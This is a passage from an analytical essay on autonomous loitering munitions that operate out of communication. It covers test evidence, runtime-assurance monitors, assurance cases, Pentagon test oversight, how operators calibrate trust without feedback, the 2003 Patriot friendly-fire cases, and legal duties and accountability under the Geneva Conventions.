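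The same directive requires reviewers to verify that an autonomous weapon can be reprogrammed quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Fast correction is valuable, but each correction puts some of the earlier evidence in doubt. Between late 2022 and September 2023, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA used machine-learning software to fly a modified F-16 called the X-62A. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Even 21 clean flights of one fixed version would support only the claim that it fails on fewer than about 13 percent of flights. The X-62A also carried safety pilots who could take over, whereas a munition has no one aboard to do so.

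Finally, identical weapons share their faults. If 100 munitions each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of a wrong attack, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 10 percent, and the chance of more than two is close to zero. If all 100 have the same fault, and one day in 1,000 has the weather that triggers it, the average number of wrong attacks is the same, but all 100 munitions attack wrongly on the same day. Flying 300 of these munitions in good weather would not reveal the fault.

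### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Since testing cannot cheaply support very low failure rates for complex software, engineers can instead restrict what that software is able to do. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor on board overrides a complex controller when it nears a set limit. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, an industry standard from 2017, describes how to apply the approach to aircraft. It works as follows:

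1. The complex controller, which may include machine learning, proposes the next manoeuvre.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits after that manoeuvre.
3. If it could, the manoeuvre goes ahead.
4. If not, a switching rule hands control to the backup, which is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when the aircraft is well inside its limits again, so that the two do not keep alternating.

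For the edge of the munition's square, the rule could be to switch when

d ≤ r + vt + e

where d is the measured distance to the edge, r is the turning radius, v is the speed, t is the delay before the turn starts and e is the allowance for position error. At 120 km/h the munition covers about 33 m a second. With a turning radius of 200 m, a one-second delay and a position error of 10 m, the backup takes over about 240 m from the edge. If the munition has lost its satellite signals and the allowance is 1.1 km, as in the earlier example, it has to take over more than 1.3 km from the edge.

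To show that the weapon will respect the boundary, engineers have to show that the monitor, the backup and the switch work, but not that the complex controller is safe. This is easier because those three parts use only a few quantities. American F-16s already carry a similar system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

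The guarantee still depends on the sensors. If the monitor and the complex controller rely on the same wrong position reading, the monitor will not stop the munition from leaving the square. The backup also needs somewhere safe to go, which may not exist for an armed aircraft above a city.

A monitor can enforce a time limit in much the same way as an area limit. It cannot establish that a target is lawful, because no small set of measurements defines a lawful target. It would not stop the attack on the captured radar, because that attack stays within every limit. Engineers could add a monitor that looks for civilians, but it would need its own complex image recognition and would no longer be simple to verify. Simpler rules, such as blocking any attack within 500 m of a listed hospital, can help a little, but that rule would not protect a field hospital that opened after launch.

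### An assurance case for the munition

Tests, proofs and intelligence reports support different parts of the belief that an attack will go as intended. An assurance case combines them in a structured argument. It states a claim, explains why the claim follows from narrower claims, gives the evidence for each narrower claim, and lists the conditions under which the evidence is valid.

For the munition, the main claim might be that if the link fails at minute 12, it will attack only an enemy military radar with no civilians nearby, and only inside the square and before minute 60. The argument is that this holds if all four claims in the table are true. The probabilities are invented, except the last, which comes from the earlier assumption of 0.5 civilian entries an hour.

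| Narrower claim | Evidence | Valid only if | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition stays within the square and the hour | Verified monitor, flights without a link | Clock and navigation errors stay within the allowance | 0.1% |
| It does not mistake a civilian transmitter for a military radar | 6,000 clean encounters | The software is unchanged and local transmitters resemble those in the tests | 1% |
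| The radar is still an enemy's, and no ceasefire has begun | Orders and intelligence from before the silence | Nothing changes during the silence | 2% |
| No civilians enter the target zone | Last pictures, earlier traffic counts | Traffic continues as before | 33% |

The chance that at least one of these claims is false is at most about 36 percent, the sum of the last column. Not all of those cases would end in harm, since the civilians may leave again or the munition may find no radar, but the main claim still lacks support.

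The claim about civilians is the weakest part of the case. If engineers ran 100 times as many seeker tests without a failure, the chance of a false match would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, but the total would fall only from 36 to 35 percent. If the commander used a five-minute permission instead, the civilian figure would fall to 4 percent and the total to about 7 percent. Laying out the case this way shows that the money for more seeker tests would be better spent elsewhere.

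An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case (an assurance case about safety) was full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A good precaution is to reward a reviewer for finding the weakest link in the case, particularly a reviewer who does not work for the programme.

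### Who checked the tests in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's independent reviewer is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 of its civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts limit how deeply and broadly the office can oversee weapons. Problems with a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

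Oversight is especially limited for weapons on a fast acquisition route called the middle tier. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route. Congress's auditors do not say how many of these involve autonomous weapons. The directive on autonomy requires rigorous testing whichever route a weapon takes and whether or not the office oversees it, but a weapon the office does not oversee may lack an independent reviewer who can challenge the tests.

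Testing methods are also behind commercial practice. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's general testing policies were not fully consistent with leading companies' practices, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and using digital twins (detailed computer models of a product). It made 13 recommendations. Earlier and more frequent testing would matter a lot for weapons whose software keeps changing.

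In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 military AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 had identified risks in operational use. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Identifying risks is a good sign, some projects were at an early stage, and 10 projects out of more than 300 are too few to represent the rest. But without monitoring after deployment, nobody will notice when a weapon's operating conditions no longer match those in its tests.

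Under a new initiative called Project Agincourt, the Pentagon intends to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to expand or drop. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter promising that no system will be "declared ready on paper". Combat provides realistic conditions and would expose many of the weaknesses that a test range hides, but for weapons out of communication the record would be badly incomplete. A unit can confirm that its munition hit a radar, but if the munition hit a bus instead, the unit's records may list it only as missing. Some of the worst failures would then have harmed other people without commanders learning of them.

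Congress may make the rules stricter. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senators Coons and Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a separate framework would write the existing review process into law, specify testing criteria, and require weapons to allow human supervision and record how they select targets. These records would help with assurance if the weapon survives or has transmitted them. The supervision requirement is harder to apply to a weapon that is expected to lose its link, since it can be designed to allow supervision and still fly for 48 minutes without any.

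### Certification instead of live control

Cummings wants governments to stop demanding "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons and demand "meaningful human certification" instead. She argues that people in combat are often too stressed and short of time to exercise real control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People made every decision, and an American radar aircraft was in contact with both the helicopters and the fighters. One controller on the radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighter pilots did not have that information. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

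She proposes that a senior decision-maker certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions it remains so. The manufacturer and the armed forces would then have to prove, through objective and rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would in similar circumstances. They would also have to show that it is protected against hacking. She would end the American policy of shielding manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. All of this would happen before launch, so it applies equally well to a weapon that is out of communication.

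One objection is that nobody knows how to certify such a weapon. Cummings admits in the same Technology and Society essay that engineers cannot predict when image recognition will misidentify something, such as a vehicle lying on its side. She argues that the burden of proof lies with those who want the weapon, so a weapon they cannot certify should stay out of service. In 2019 she thought that only weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, which strike fixed, well-mapped targets, met this standard. Image recognition has improved since then, but engineers cannot use a higher average score to predict when the remaining errors will occur.

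Comparing the weapon with people is also difficult. If experienced crews misidentify 1 percent of targets, about 300 representative trials without an error could show that a weapon does better. If they misidentify one in 10,000, about 30,000 such trials would be needed. A weapon could also be better on average but much worse in a few situations, for example when soldiers are surrendering. Cummings's standard includes responses to unexpected events, which would cover some of these situations if testers thought of them. When a weapon is out of communication, the realistic alternative is often to wait until the link works again rather than to send a pilot, so a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a stressed pilot may still make more than an army that waits.

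Certification also cannot account for events after launch. If a commander certifies the radar on condition that no friendly troops have captured it, the munition cannot check that condition. A defender of Cummings could reply that the certificate should expire quickly, but under steady jamming it would then have the same drawback as a short permission.

Schraagen defends the idea of meaningful human control, which Cummings wants to drop. He argues that no machine is fully autonomous, because every machine works within bounds that people have set, and that these bounds make such control possible. Cummings comes close to this view when she writes that the most meaningful control over offensive weapons is deciding in advance which targets to attack and in what conditions, so the two disagree more about what to call this preparation than about the preparation itself.

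Where a link is available, an army can use both certification and human supervision. In the example above, certification might establish that the munition goes wrong in no more than 2 percent of missions, and a good supervisor would then reduce that to 0.2 percent. Where no link is available, the army has to rely on certification alone, and somebody other than the manufacturer has to be able to reject the evidence. That may be the hardest part of Cummings's proposal to carry out, because the independent test office has lost nearly 100 posts.

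## Why trust is hard to set correctly without live data

Sound test evidence protects people only if commanders act on it. A commander who has read that the munition goes wrong in 2 percent of missions may still use it as if it never does after a dozen launches with no reported problems. Another may refuse to launch it because of one widely known mistake.

### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

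Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behavior, and it can differ from trust. For example, an operator may distrust a munition but launch it anyway because nothing else is available.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For a weapon, that means relying on it as far as it is dependable in the current conditions, and no further. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the resulting behaviour misuse and disuse, respectively. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not notice that the automated navigation had malfunctioned. The ship drifted off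 course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

Trust also has to be specific, differing between a system's functions and changing with the situation. Operators who have used a weapon only with a working link have seen how well it performs with a supervisor, but not how well it performs alone. In the earlier example, a supervisor cut wrong attacks from 2 percent of missions to 0.2 percent. An operator who has seen 500 supervised missions would have seen about one wrong attack. If that operator then sends the munition into heavy jamming with the same trust, wrong attacks will be ten times as common as the operator expects.

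### How people learn what to trust

People normally adjust their trust in a system by watching it succeed and fail. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), participants supervised a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers modelled each person's impression of the swarm by comparing its recent performance with expectations. The munition in the example gives people no recent performance to observe for 48 minutes.

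An ideal learner would follow a simple rule, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use as a benchmark. Suppose a person expects a system to be right with probability p, and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on S earlier trials. After c successes and f failures, the new expectation should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

If an operator starts with an expectation of 80 percent and S = 10, then sees five correct attacks (c = 5) and five wrong ones (f = 5), the expectation should fall to (8 + 5) / 20 = 65 percent. If the operator never learns how those ten attacks ended, c and f stay at zero and the expectation stays at 80 percent.

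People adjust their trust unevenly. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people made 7,200 decisions with AI advice, learned each time whether the AI had been right, and then estimated its future accuracy. In 67.3 percent of cases, the estimate did not change. Some participants may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider, so this does not prove that they learned nothing. Estimates were more likely to change when the result differed sharply from what the person expected. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) similarly notes that seeing errors strongly affects people's trust. Loss of contact therefore hides the failures that an operator who trusts a weapon too much most needs to see.

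### Whether people need feedback

The case against relying on experience with a silent weapon has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To calibrate trust through experience, people need to learn how the system's actions turned out.
2. Loss of contact delays that information, reduces it or makes it unrepresentative.
3. So experience alone does not calibrate trust in a weapon that operates out of communication.

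*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the need for feedback. In its third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then got advice from an AI system on five of them. On the first four, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure about. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. Some held a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table gives the share of students who gave up that correct answer.

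| Advice and feedback | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. The hint rows show the same pattern, and they are closer to the case of a weapon because an operator does not debate with a weapon.

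Even with feedback, two-thirds of the students who had seen an adviser make no mistakes followed its first wrong advice. A long record without errors could likewise lead a weapon's crew to trust it when it is wrong.

In two earlier experiments by the same team, students discussed a final question they felt unsure about. With feedback, 95 percent accepted the adviser's answer when the adviser had always been right, and 61 percent did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent. Trust seems to have started high and fallen only when people saw bad results. If weapon crews are similar, those who hear nothing would keep whatever level of trust they had formed from training or a manufacturer's brochure. But these were students answering quiz questions with no lives at stake, and trained crews may start out more sceptical.

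Other recent experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people AI recommendations without explicit feedback and found no overall learning over time. *CRiDiT* (2026), a small test of software that compares a person's trust with a machine's measured performance, found that people's trust mostly did not respond when the machine got worse.

However, Jones and colleagues cite older studies in which people judged advisers correctly without feedback. For example, someone who hears that the US Constitution dates from 1450 can doubt the source without being told the correct date. Operators with live video have similar clues, since they can see a munition circling a bus. When the link fails, they lose both these clues and feedback on the results.

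### Late, missing and one-sided reports

Loss of contact can delay feedback without making it inaccurate, as when an underwater vehicle returns after a week with a complete record, but the delay still makes the feedback harder to use. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command aircraft in a naval game, with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. The effects of each decision emerged only over later steps. After a poor score, many players launched their attacks later in the next game, although the timing of their defence affected the score more. No group received immediate results, so the experiment cannot show that the delay caused this. But it suggests that a commander who learns of a wrong attack a week later might blame the target recognition when the real cause was a mistyped boundary.

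If successes and failures go unreported equally often, the missing reports slow learning but don't necessarily mislead anyone. With a loitering munition, failures probably go unreported more often because a hit on the right radar is easier to confirm than a hit on anything else, as with the combat records discussed earlier.

Suppose the munition attacks correctly 90 percent of the time, and the force later confirms 95 percent of the correct attacks but only 30 percent of the errors. Out of 1,000 attacks:

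| Attack | Total | Confirmed | Never resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 885 | 115 |

In the confirmed record, 855 of 885 attacks are correct, so the error rate appears to be about 3 percent when it is really 10 percent.

More experience does not correct this, because the error comes from the sample of attacks that get reported. After complete reports on 100 attacks, an operator who starts at 80 percent, as before, and follows the ideal rule would expect about 89 percent success, which is nearly right. With the one-sided reports, the same operator would expect about 95 percent after 100 attacks and 96 percent after 1,000.

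The record also hides deterioration. If an enemy decoy doubles the true error rate from 10 to 20 percent, the confirmed record will show about 7 percent, which is still lower than the true rate before the decoy appeared.

An analyst can put bounds on the error rate by counting the unresolved attacks first as all correct, then as all wrong. With 115 unresolved attacks, the bounds are 3 percent and 14.5 percent. That range is wide, but it contains the true rate. In this example, 61 percent of the unresolved attacks were errors, so treating them as probable successes would be a serious mistake.

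Incomplete reporting can also make a weapon seem less reliable than it is. Headquarters will learn quickly of a wrong attack that kills friendly troops or that a bystander films, but it may not be able to confirm routine hits on remote radars. If the force learned of 95 percent of errors but only 30 percent of successes, the apparent error rate would be 26 percent, and commanders might abandon a useful weapon. All these confirmation rates are invented. A real force would not know its own rates, because calculating them would require knowing how many errors it had missed.

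### Missiles and human subordinates

Armed forces have long relied on weapons and troops they cannot watch, such as missiles they cannot recall and patrols under radio silence. If that is reasonable, one might ask why an autonomous weapon needs anything more.

People get better feedback from missiles than from the munition. Engineers test missiles on instrumented ranges, flights last seconds or minutes, and the crew can often see on radar whether the target has disappeared. A person has usually chosen the target, so the crew only has to trust the missile to reach it.

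The patrol is a harder case, because the officer may know nothing about it until morning. Lee and See accept that trust can replace supervision when direct observation is impractical. They describe three grounds for trust: performance (how well someone or something has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what it is for). An officer has all three for a patrol, because its members have a record, the officer knows how they were trained, and they want roughly what the officer wants. Lee and See add that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance.

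A patrol that reached the captured radar and found its own side's troops there would hold its fire without being told to, but the munition would attack because it acts only on its target profile. The patrol also comes back and answers questions. Soldiers may hide their mistakes, so this feedback is biased too, but an officer can question each of them separately.

People can therefore reasonably rely on a weapon that is out of communication if they have other grounds, such as tests in matching conditions and a thorough knowledge of how it works. The comparison disproves the broader claim that nobody should rely on what they cannot observe, but the narrower conclusion about experience still holds.

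### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Operators can misjudge how far to trust a weapon even when they have physical access to it, as happened when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March when a battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

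Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry into the Tornado had found no single cause. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's radio query, had failed. The Patriot's software also used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The programmers had based these criteria on missiles from around the world, but according to the ministry's summary, they should have used the known Iraqi threat. The summary also lists the crews' training as a factor. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had about a minute to decide.

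The battery was partly out of communication and operating in "autonomous mode", which here means apart from its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) links this to the battery's communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. People still fired the missile, but they knew less about the surrounding airspace than a connected crew would have.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and concluded that the systems had too much autonomy. According to SpaceNews, it also found that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the panel still called the Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If it did, two of the 11 targets it destroyed were friendly.

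Trust that was too general may have contributed to Patriot friendly fire. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army admitted in a briefing that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. A crew that was right to trust the system against ballistic missiles could have mistakenly extended that trust to its classification of a descending jet.

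However, the inquiries did not measure how much the crews trusted the weapons. A soldier who has a minute to decide, under rules that permit self-defence, may follow the machine without trusting it much. The shootings are good evidence that people beside a weapon can rely on it wrongly, but weaker evidence about why they do.

The Army learned of both mistakes quickly, because the victims were allied aircrew whose governments investigated. It later reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. If a munition that was out of communication hit an unidentified truck by mistake, there might never be an inquiry. Even clear feedback does not ensure a remedy. The Defense Science Board said the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never been robustly fixed, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

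### Supplying the missing feedback

The most direct remedy is to rehearse with the link cut. During a training flight with an inert warhead, an instructor disconnects the crew while range instruments keep tracking the munition. The crew write down where they think it is, what it has done and how sure they are. The instructor then shows them the range recording, which gives them prompt and complete feedback on both the weapon and their own guesses.

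A crew may still see too few failures. If the munition fails 10 percent of the time, about one crew in eight will complete 20 rehearsals without seeing a failure (0.9^20 ≈ 12 percent). Instructors can stage extra failures, but they should tell crews that the weapon actually fails less often, or the crews may trust it too little. Rehearsals on a training range also don't show how the munition behaves when an enemy is using decoys.

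Another approach is to have the weapon report how confident its software is in each match. These figures are useful only if they are calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the matches rated at 90 percent are correct. Engineers have to check this against outcomes, and a one-sided record can mislead them too. If the munition rated every attack in the table at 97 percent, that figure would be almost equal to the accuracy in the confirmed record, although only 90 percent of all the attacks were correct.

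Some confidence figures measure how strongly software prefers an action, not how likely the action is to be right. In Parakh and Feigh's game, for example, the advisers' score came from the probability that their software assigned to the chosen action. Biswas and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence displays helped to calibrate trust, but better-calibrated trust did not guarantee better decisions. Nobody can read the munition's confidence figure while the munition is out of communication, so the figure would have to be used before launch or on board, for instance to block any attack below a set confidence.

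Independent damage assessment corrects the record itself. A team outside the launching unit picks attacks at random, including those in which the munition went missing, and finds out what each one hit. If it resolved 100 of the 1,000 attacks in the example, it would expect to find about ten errors, and its estimate would usually fall between 4 and 16 percent. That is less precise than a figure from 885 confirmed attacks, but it is centred on the true error rate. Reaching the sites is difficult because they may be in enemy territory, and if the team skips the dangerous ones, the sample is no longer random.

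A force could also gradually extend the time a munition may operate without contact, from at most five minutes to ten and then 30, as its record allows. This limits the harm while people are still learning, but it fails if the record is one-sided. If headquarters approves each extension when the apparent error rate is below 5 percent, then with the confirmation rates above, a munition that goes wrong in 14 percent of its attacks would qualify. Headquarters should therefore count only rehearsals and randomly assessed attacks towards an extension.

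A weapon's success during short silences is also weak evidence that it will succeed during long ones, because more can change on the ground. On the earlier assumption about civilian traffic, somebody is more than five times as likely to enter the target zone in 30 minutes as in five. Each extension of the time allowed out of communication therefore needs evidence for the longer period.

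## Who is responsible while contact is lost

A commander can test a munition thoroughly, rely on it only as far as the evidence supports, and still learn the next day that it struck a radar and killed a family beside it. If the communication link had been working, somebody might have had a legal duty to call off the attack. Lawyers and governments disagree about what happens to that duty when nobody can reach the weapon, and about who is responsible for the deaths.

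### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the main treaty rules on attacks. Article 57(2)(b) requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A civilian near the radar therefore does not automatically make the attack unlawful. If the radar is guiding missiles towards aircraft, the law may permit an attack that endangers one passer-by, but probably not one that endangers a full bus.

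The rule depends on someone noticing the problem and still being able to act on it. Loss of contact can prevent either. A bus may pull up beside the radar at minute 30 without anyone at headquarters seeing it, or a commander may see the bus clearly through a second drone but have no way to stop the munition.

One view is that the duty lapses when nobody can carry it out, as when a missile in flight cannot be recalled. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC considers a similar rule binding on all states as customary law. That rule requires states only to do "everything feasible" to cancel an attack, and cancelling is not feasible if the weapon cannot receive orders.

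The other view is that the duty to cancel an attack moves to the time before launch and adds to what the commander must do then. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. An officer who picks a weapon that may become unreachable therefore has to compensate, for instance with tighter limits or better knowledge of the area. Otherwise an army could avoid the duty to cancel attacks by building weapons without a radio. Taken too far, though, this view would forbid artillery, since nobody can recall a shell after firing it.

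The treaty's wording favours the view that the duty lapses, because a rule can hardly require the impossible. But that settles only what the commander must do after minute 12. The precautions required when choosing a weapon apply either way, so the dispute is about how much the inability to recall a weapon should count against choosing it. It counts for little with a missile that is in the air for a minute, and for much more with a munition that searches for 48 minutes.

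### A bus at minute 30, a white flag at minute 35

Suppose a bus full of civilians stops beside the radar at minute 30 and is still there at minute 42. If the duty to cancel ended when the link was lost, an investigator would ask only whether the launch was reasonable given the information available at the time.

If the duty moved to before launch, the investigator would also ask why the commander allowed 60 minutes. On the earlier assumptions, a five-minute permission would have cut the chance of a civilian entering the target zone while it lasted from 33 to 4 percent. The commander might reply that steady jamming would have made a five-minute permission useless. That is a good reason for allowing 60 minutes if the radar was endangering aircrews that evening, but not if another munition could have attacked it the next day.

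On either view, a commander who loses the link is not excused from acting. A commander who sees the bus through a second drone can still send abort commands over a backup radio or warn people in the square. As long as any such step might work, the commander cannot claim that cancelling the attack was impossible.

Suppose that the radar's crew walk out at minute 35 with a white flag and leave the transmitter on. The rule on cancelling attacks does not mention surrender, but Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as having surrendered. Nobody recognised this surrender, but the words "should recognise" make that a weak defence if the attacker chose a weapon that could not recognise one.

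In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, surrendered to an unarmed American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. They could do so because people on the ship were watching the drone's video. Nobody would see a surrender signal from the radar crew at minute 35, because the weapon is out of contact.

Planning before launch also accounts for surrenders less well than for traffic. Staff can count vehicles on a road for a week, but they have no similar way to predict when troops will surrender. Because troops are most likely to give up when their position is about to fall, the commander can keep the munition away from positions that friendly troops are about to overrun. The commander can also set a short time limit, but the weapon would still be unable to recognise a white flag under either precaution.

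The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly for this reason. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. It considers attacks on tanks, warships and military radars much less risky, because these are military "by nature". A bus that has carried soldiers, by contrast, may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The munition in the example targets a radar, which is military by nature, but it could still kill the crew standing beside the radar.

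### Care or capacity

Governments argued over the same question in Geneva, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked at an earlier session whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a debate in the group's final week, shows that governments still disagreed widely.

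Norway objected to a draft sentence because it read the sentence as saying that a decision made before activation is always sufficient. It argued that the duty of constant care requires reassessment when circumstances change, and proposed that people "must retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgments. Singapore considered a similar proposal unworkable. It argued that the proposal implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Singapore also pointed out that the law is based on the effects people expect and does not require perfect prediction.

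Norway answered that it was not asking for constant control, but that when the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This largely answers the objection about air defence, but the munition in the example might still not meet Norway's wording, because circumstances may well require reassessment between minutes 12 and 60, when nobody could apply the result.

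Pakistan's delegate explained the disagreement most clearly by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the law requires only care, a diligent commander has met the obligation whatever the weapon then does, but if it requires capacity, diligence is not enough when nobody can communicate with the weapon.

Several states place human judgment mainly before launch. Israel said that people can exercise this judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision, and it opposed requiring a human determination for each use. The United Kingdom argued that people judge the expected effects and then carry out that judgment through controls on both the weapon and the setting in which they use it. Armies already limit mines and missiles this way. However, the approach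 depends on the conditions behind the judgment staying the same, and the earlier example of the captured radar shows that they may change.

The ICRC took a position between the two. It told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects in a specific attack. That sounds more flexible than its 2019 insistence on live supervision, but the ICRC also treated every control measure in the draft as required, unlike Canada, Israel and others.

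### The accountability gap

If nobody could have stopped the attack on the bus, it may seem that nobody is to blame for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave this worry its best-known form in 2007. Applied to a weapon out of communication, the argument is as follows:

1. When a weapon kills people unlawfully, some person should answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. People are to blame only for harm that they intended, could have foreseen or could have prevented.
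4. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody intended or could have foreseen that particular attack, and with the link down nobody could have prevented it.
5. So some unlawful killings leave nobody to blame.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, drew a similar conclusion, telling the Geneva group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Panama argued that control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible.

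Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. The *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December 2025 working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), rules out transferring responsibility to machines.

Defenders of autonomous weapons usually dispute the fourth premise. A driver who sets off with faulty brakes is to blame for hitting a pedestrian, even though the driver could not have known which one. Likewise, the commander could have foreseen that civilians might arrive while the weapon was unreachable, even without foreseeing this bus. On this view, commanders are responsible for launching under uncertainty they could foresee. Losing contact can even strengthen the case against them, because an officer who expects jamming knows beforehand that nobody may be able to correct a mistake.

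This reply works well for military discipline, where an army can punish an officer for carelessness. It isn't needed to hold a state responsible, because under Article 91 of the protocol a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. A state may therefore owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases of attacks on civilians, but it remains unsettled whether recklessness is enough elsewhere.

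Numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the munition makes a wrong attack in 2 percent of missions, as assumed earlier, and a headquarters plans 200 missions. The chance of at least one wrong attack is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98 percent.

The staff who approve the plan can be almost certain that a wrong attack will happen, even though the officer who launches any one munition can be 98 percent confident that it will not go wrong. Prosecutors usually look for the person closest to the deaths, but here the people with the clearest knowledge of the harm are further up the chain of command.

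So the responsibility gap is real but narrower than claimed, because it mainly concerns individual criminal guilt. An army could reduce it by recording before launch who set the time limit, who chose the fallback and who accepted the test evidence. Investigators would still have to find out what the weapon did, and a loitering munition may have destroyed the only record when it exploded.

### Mission command

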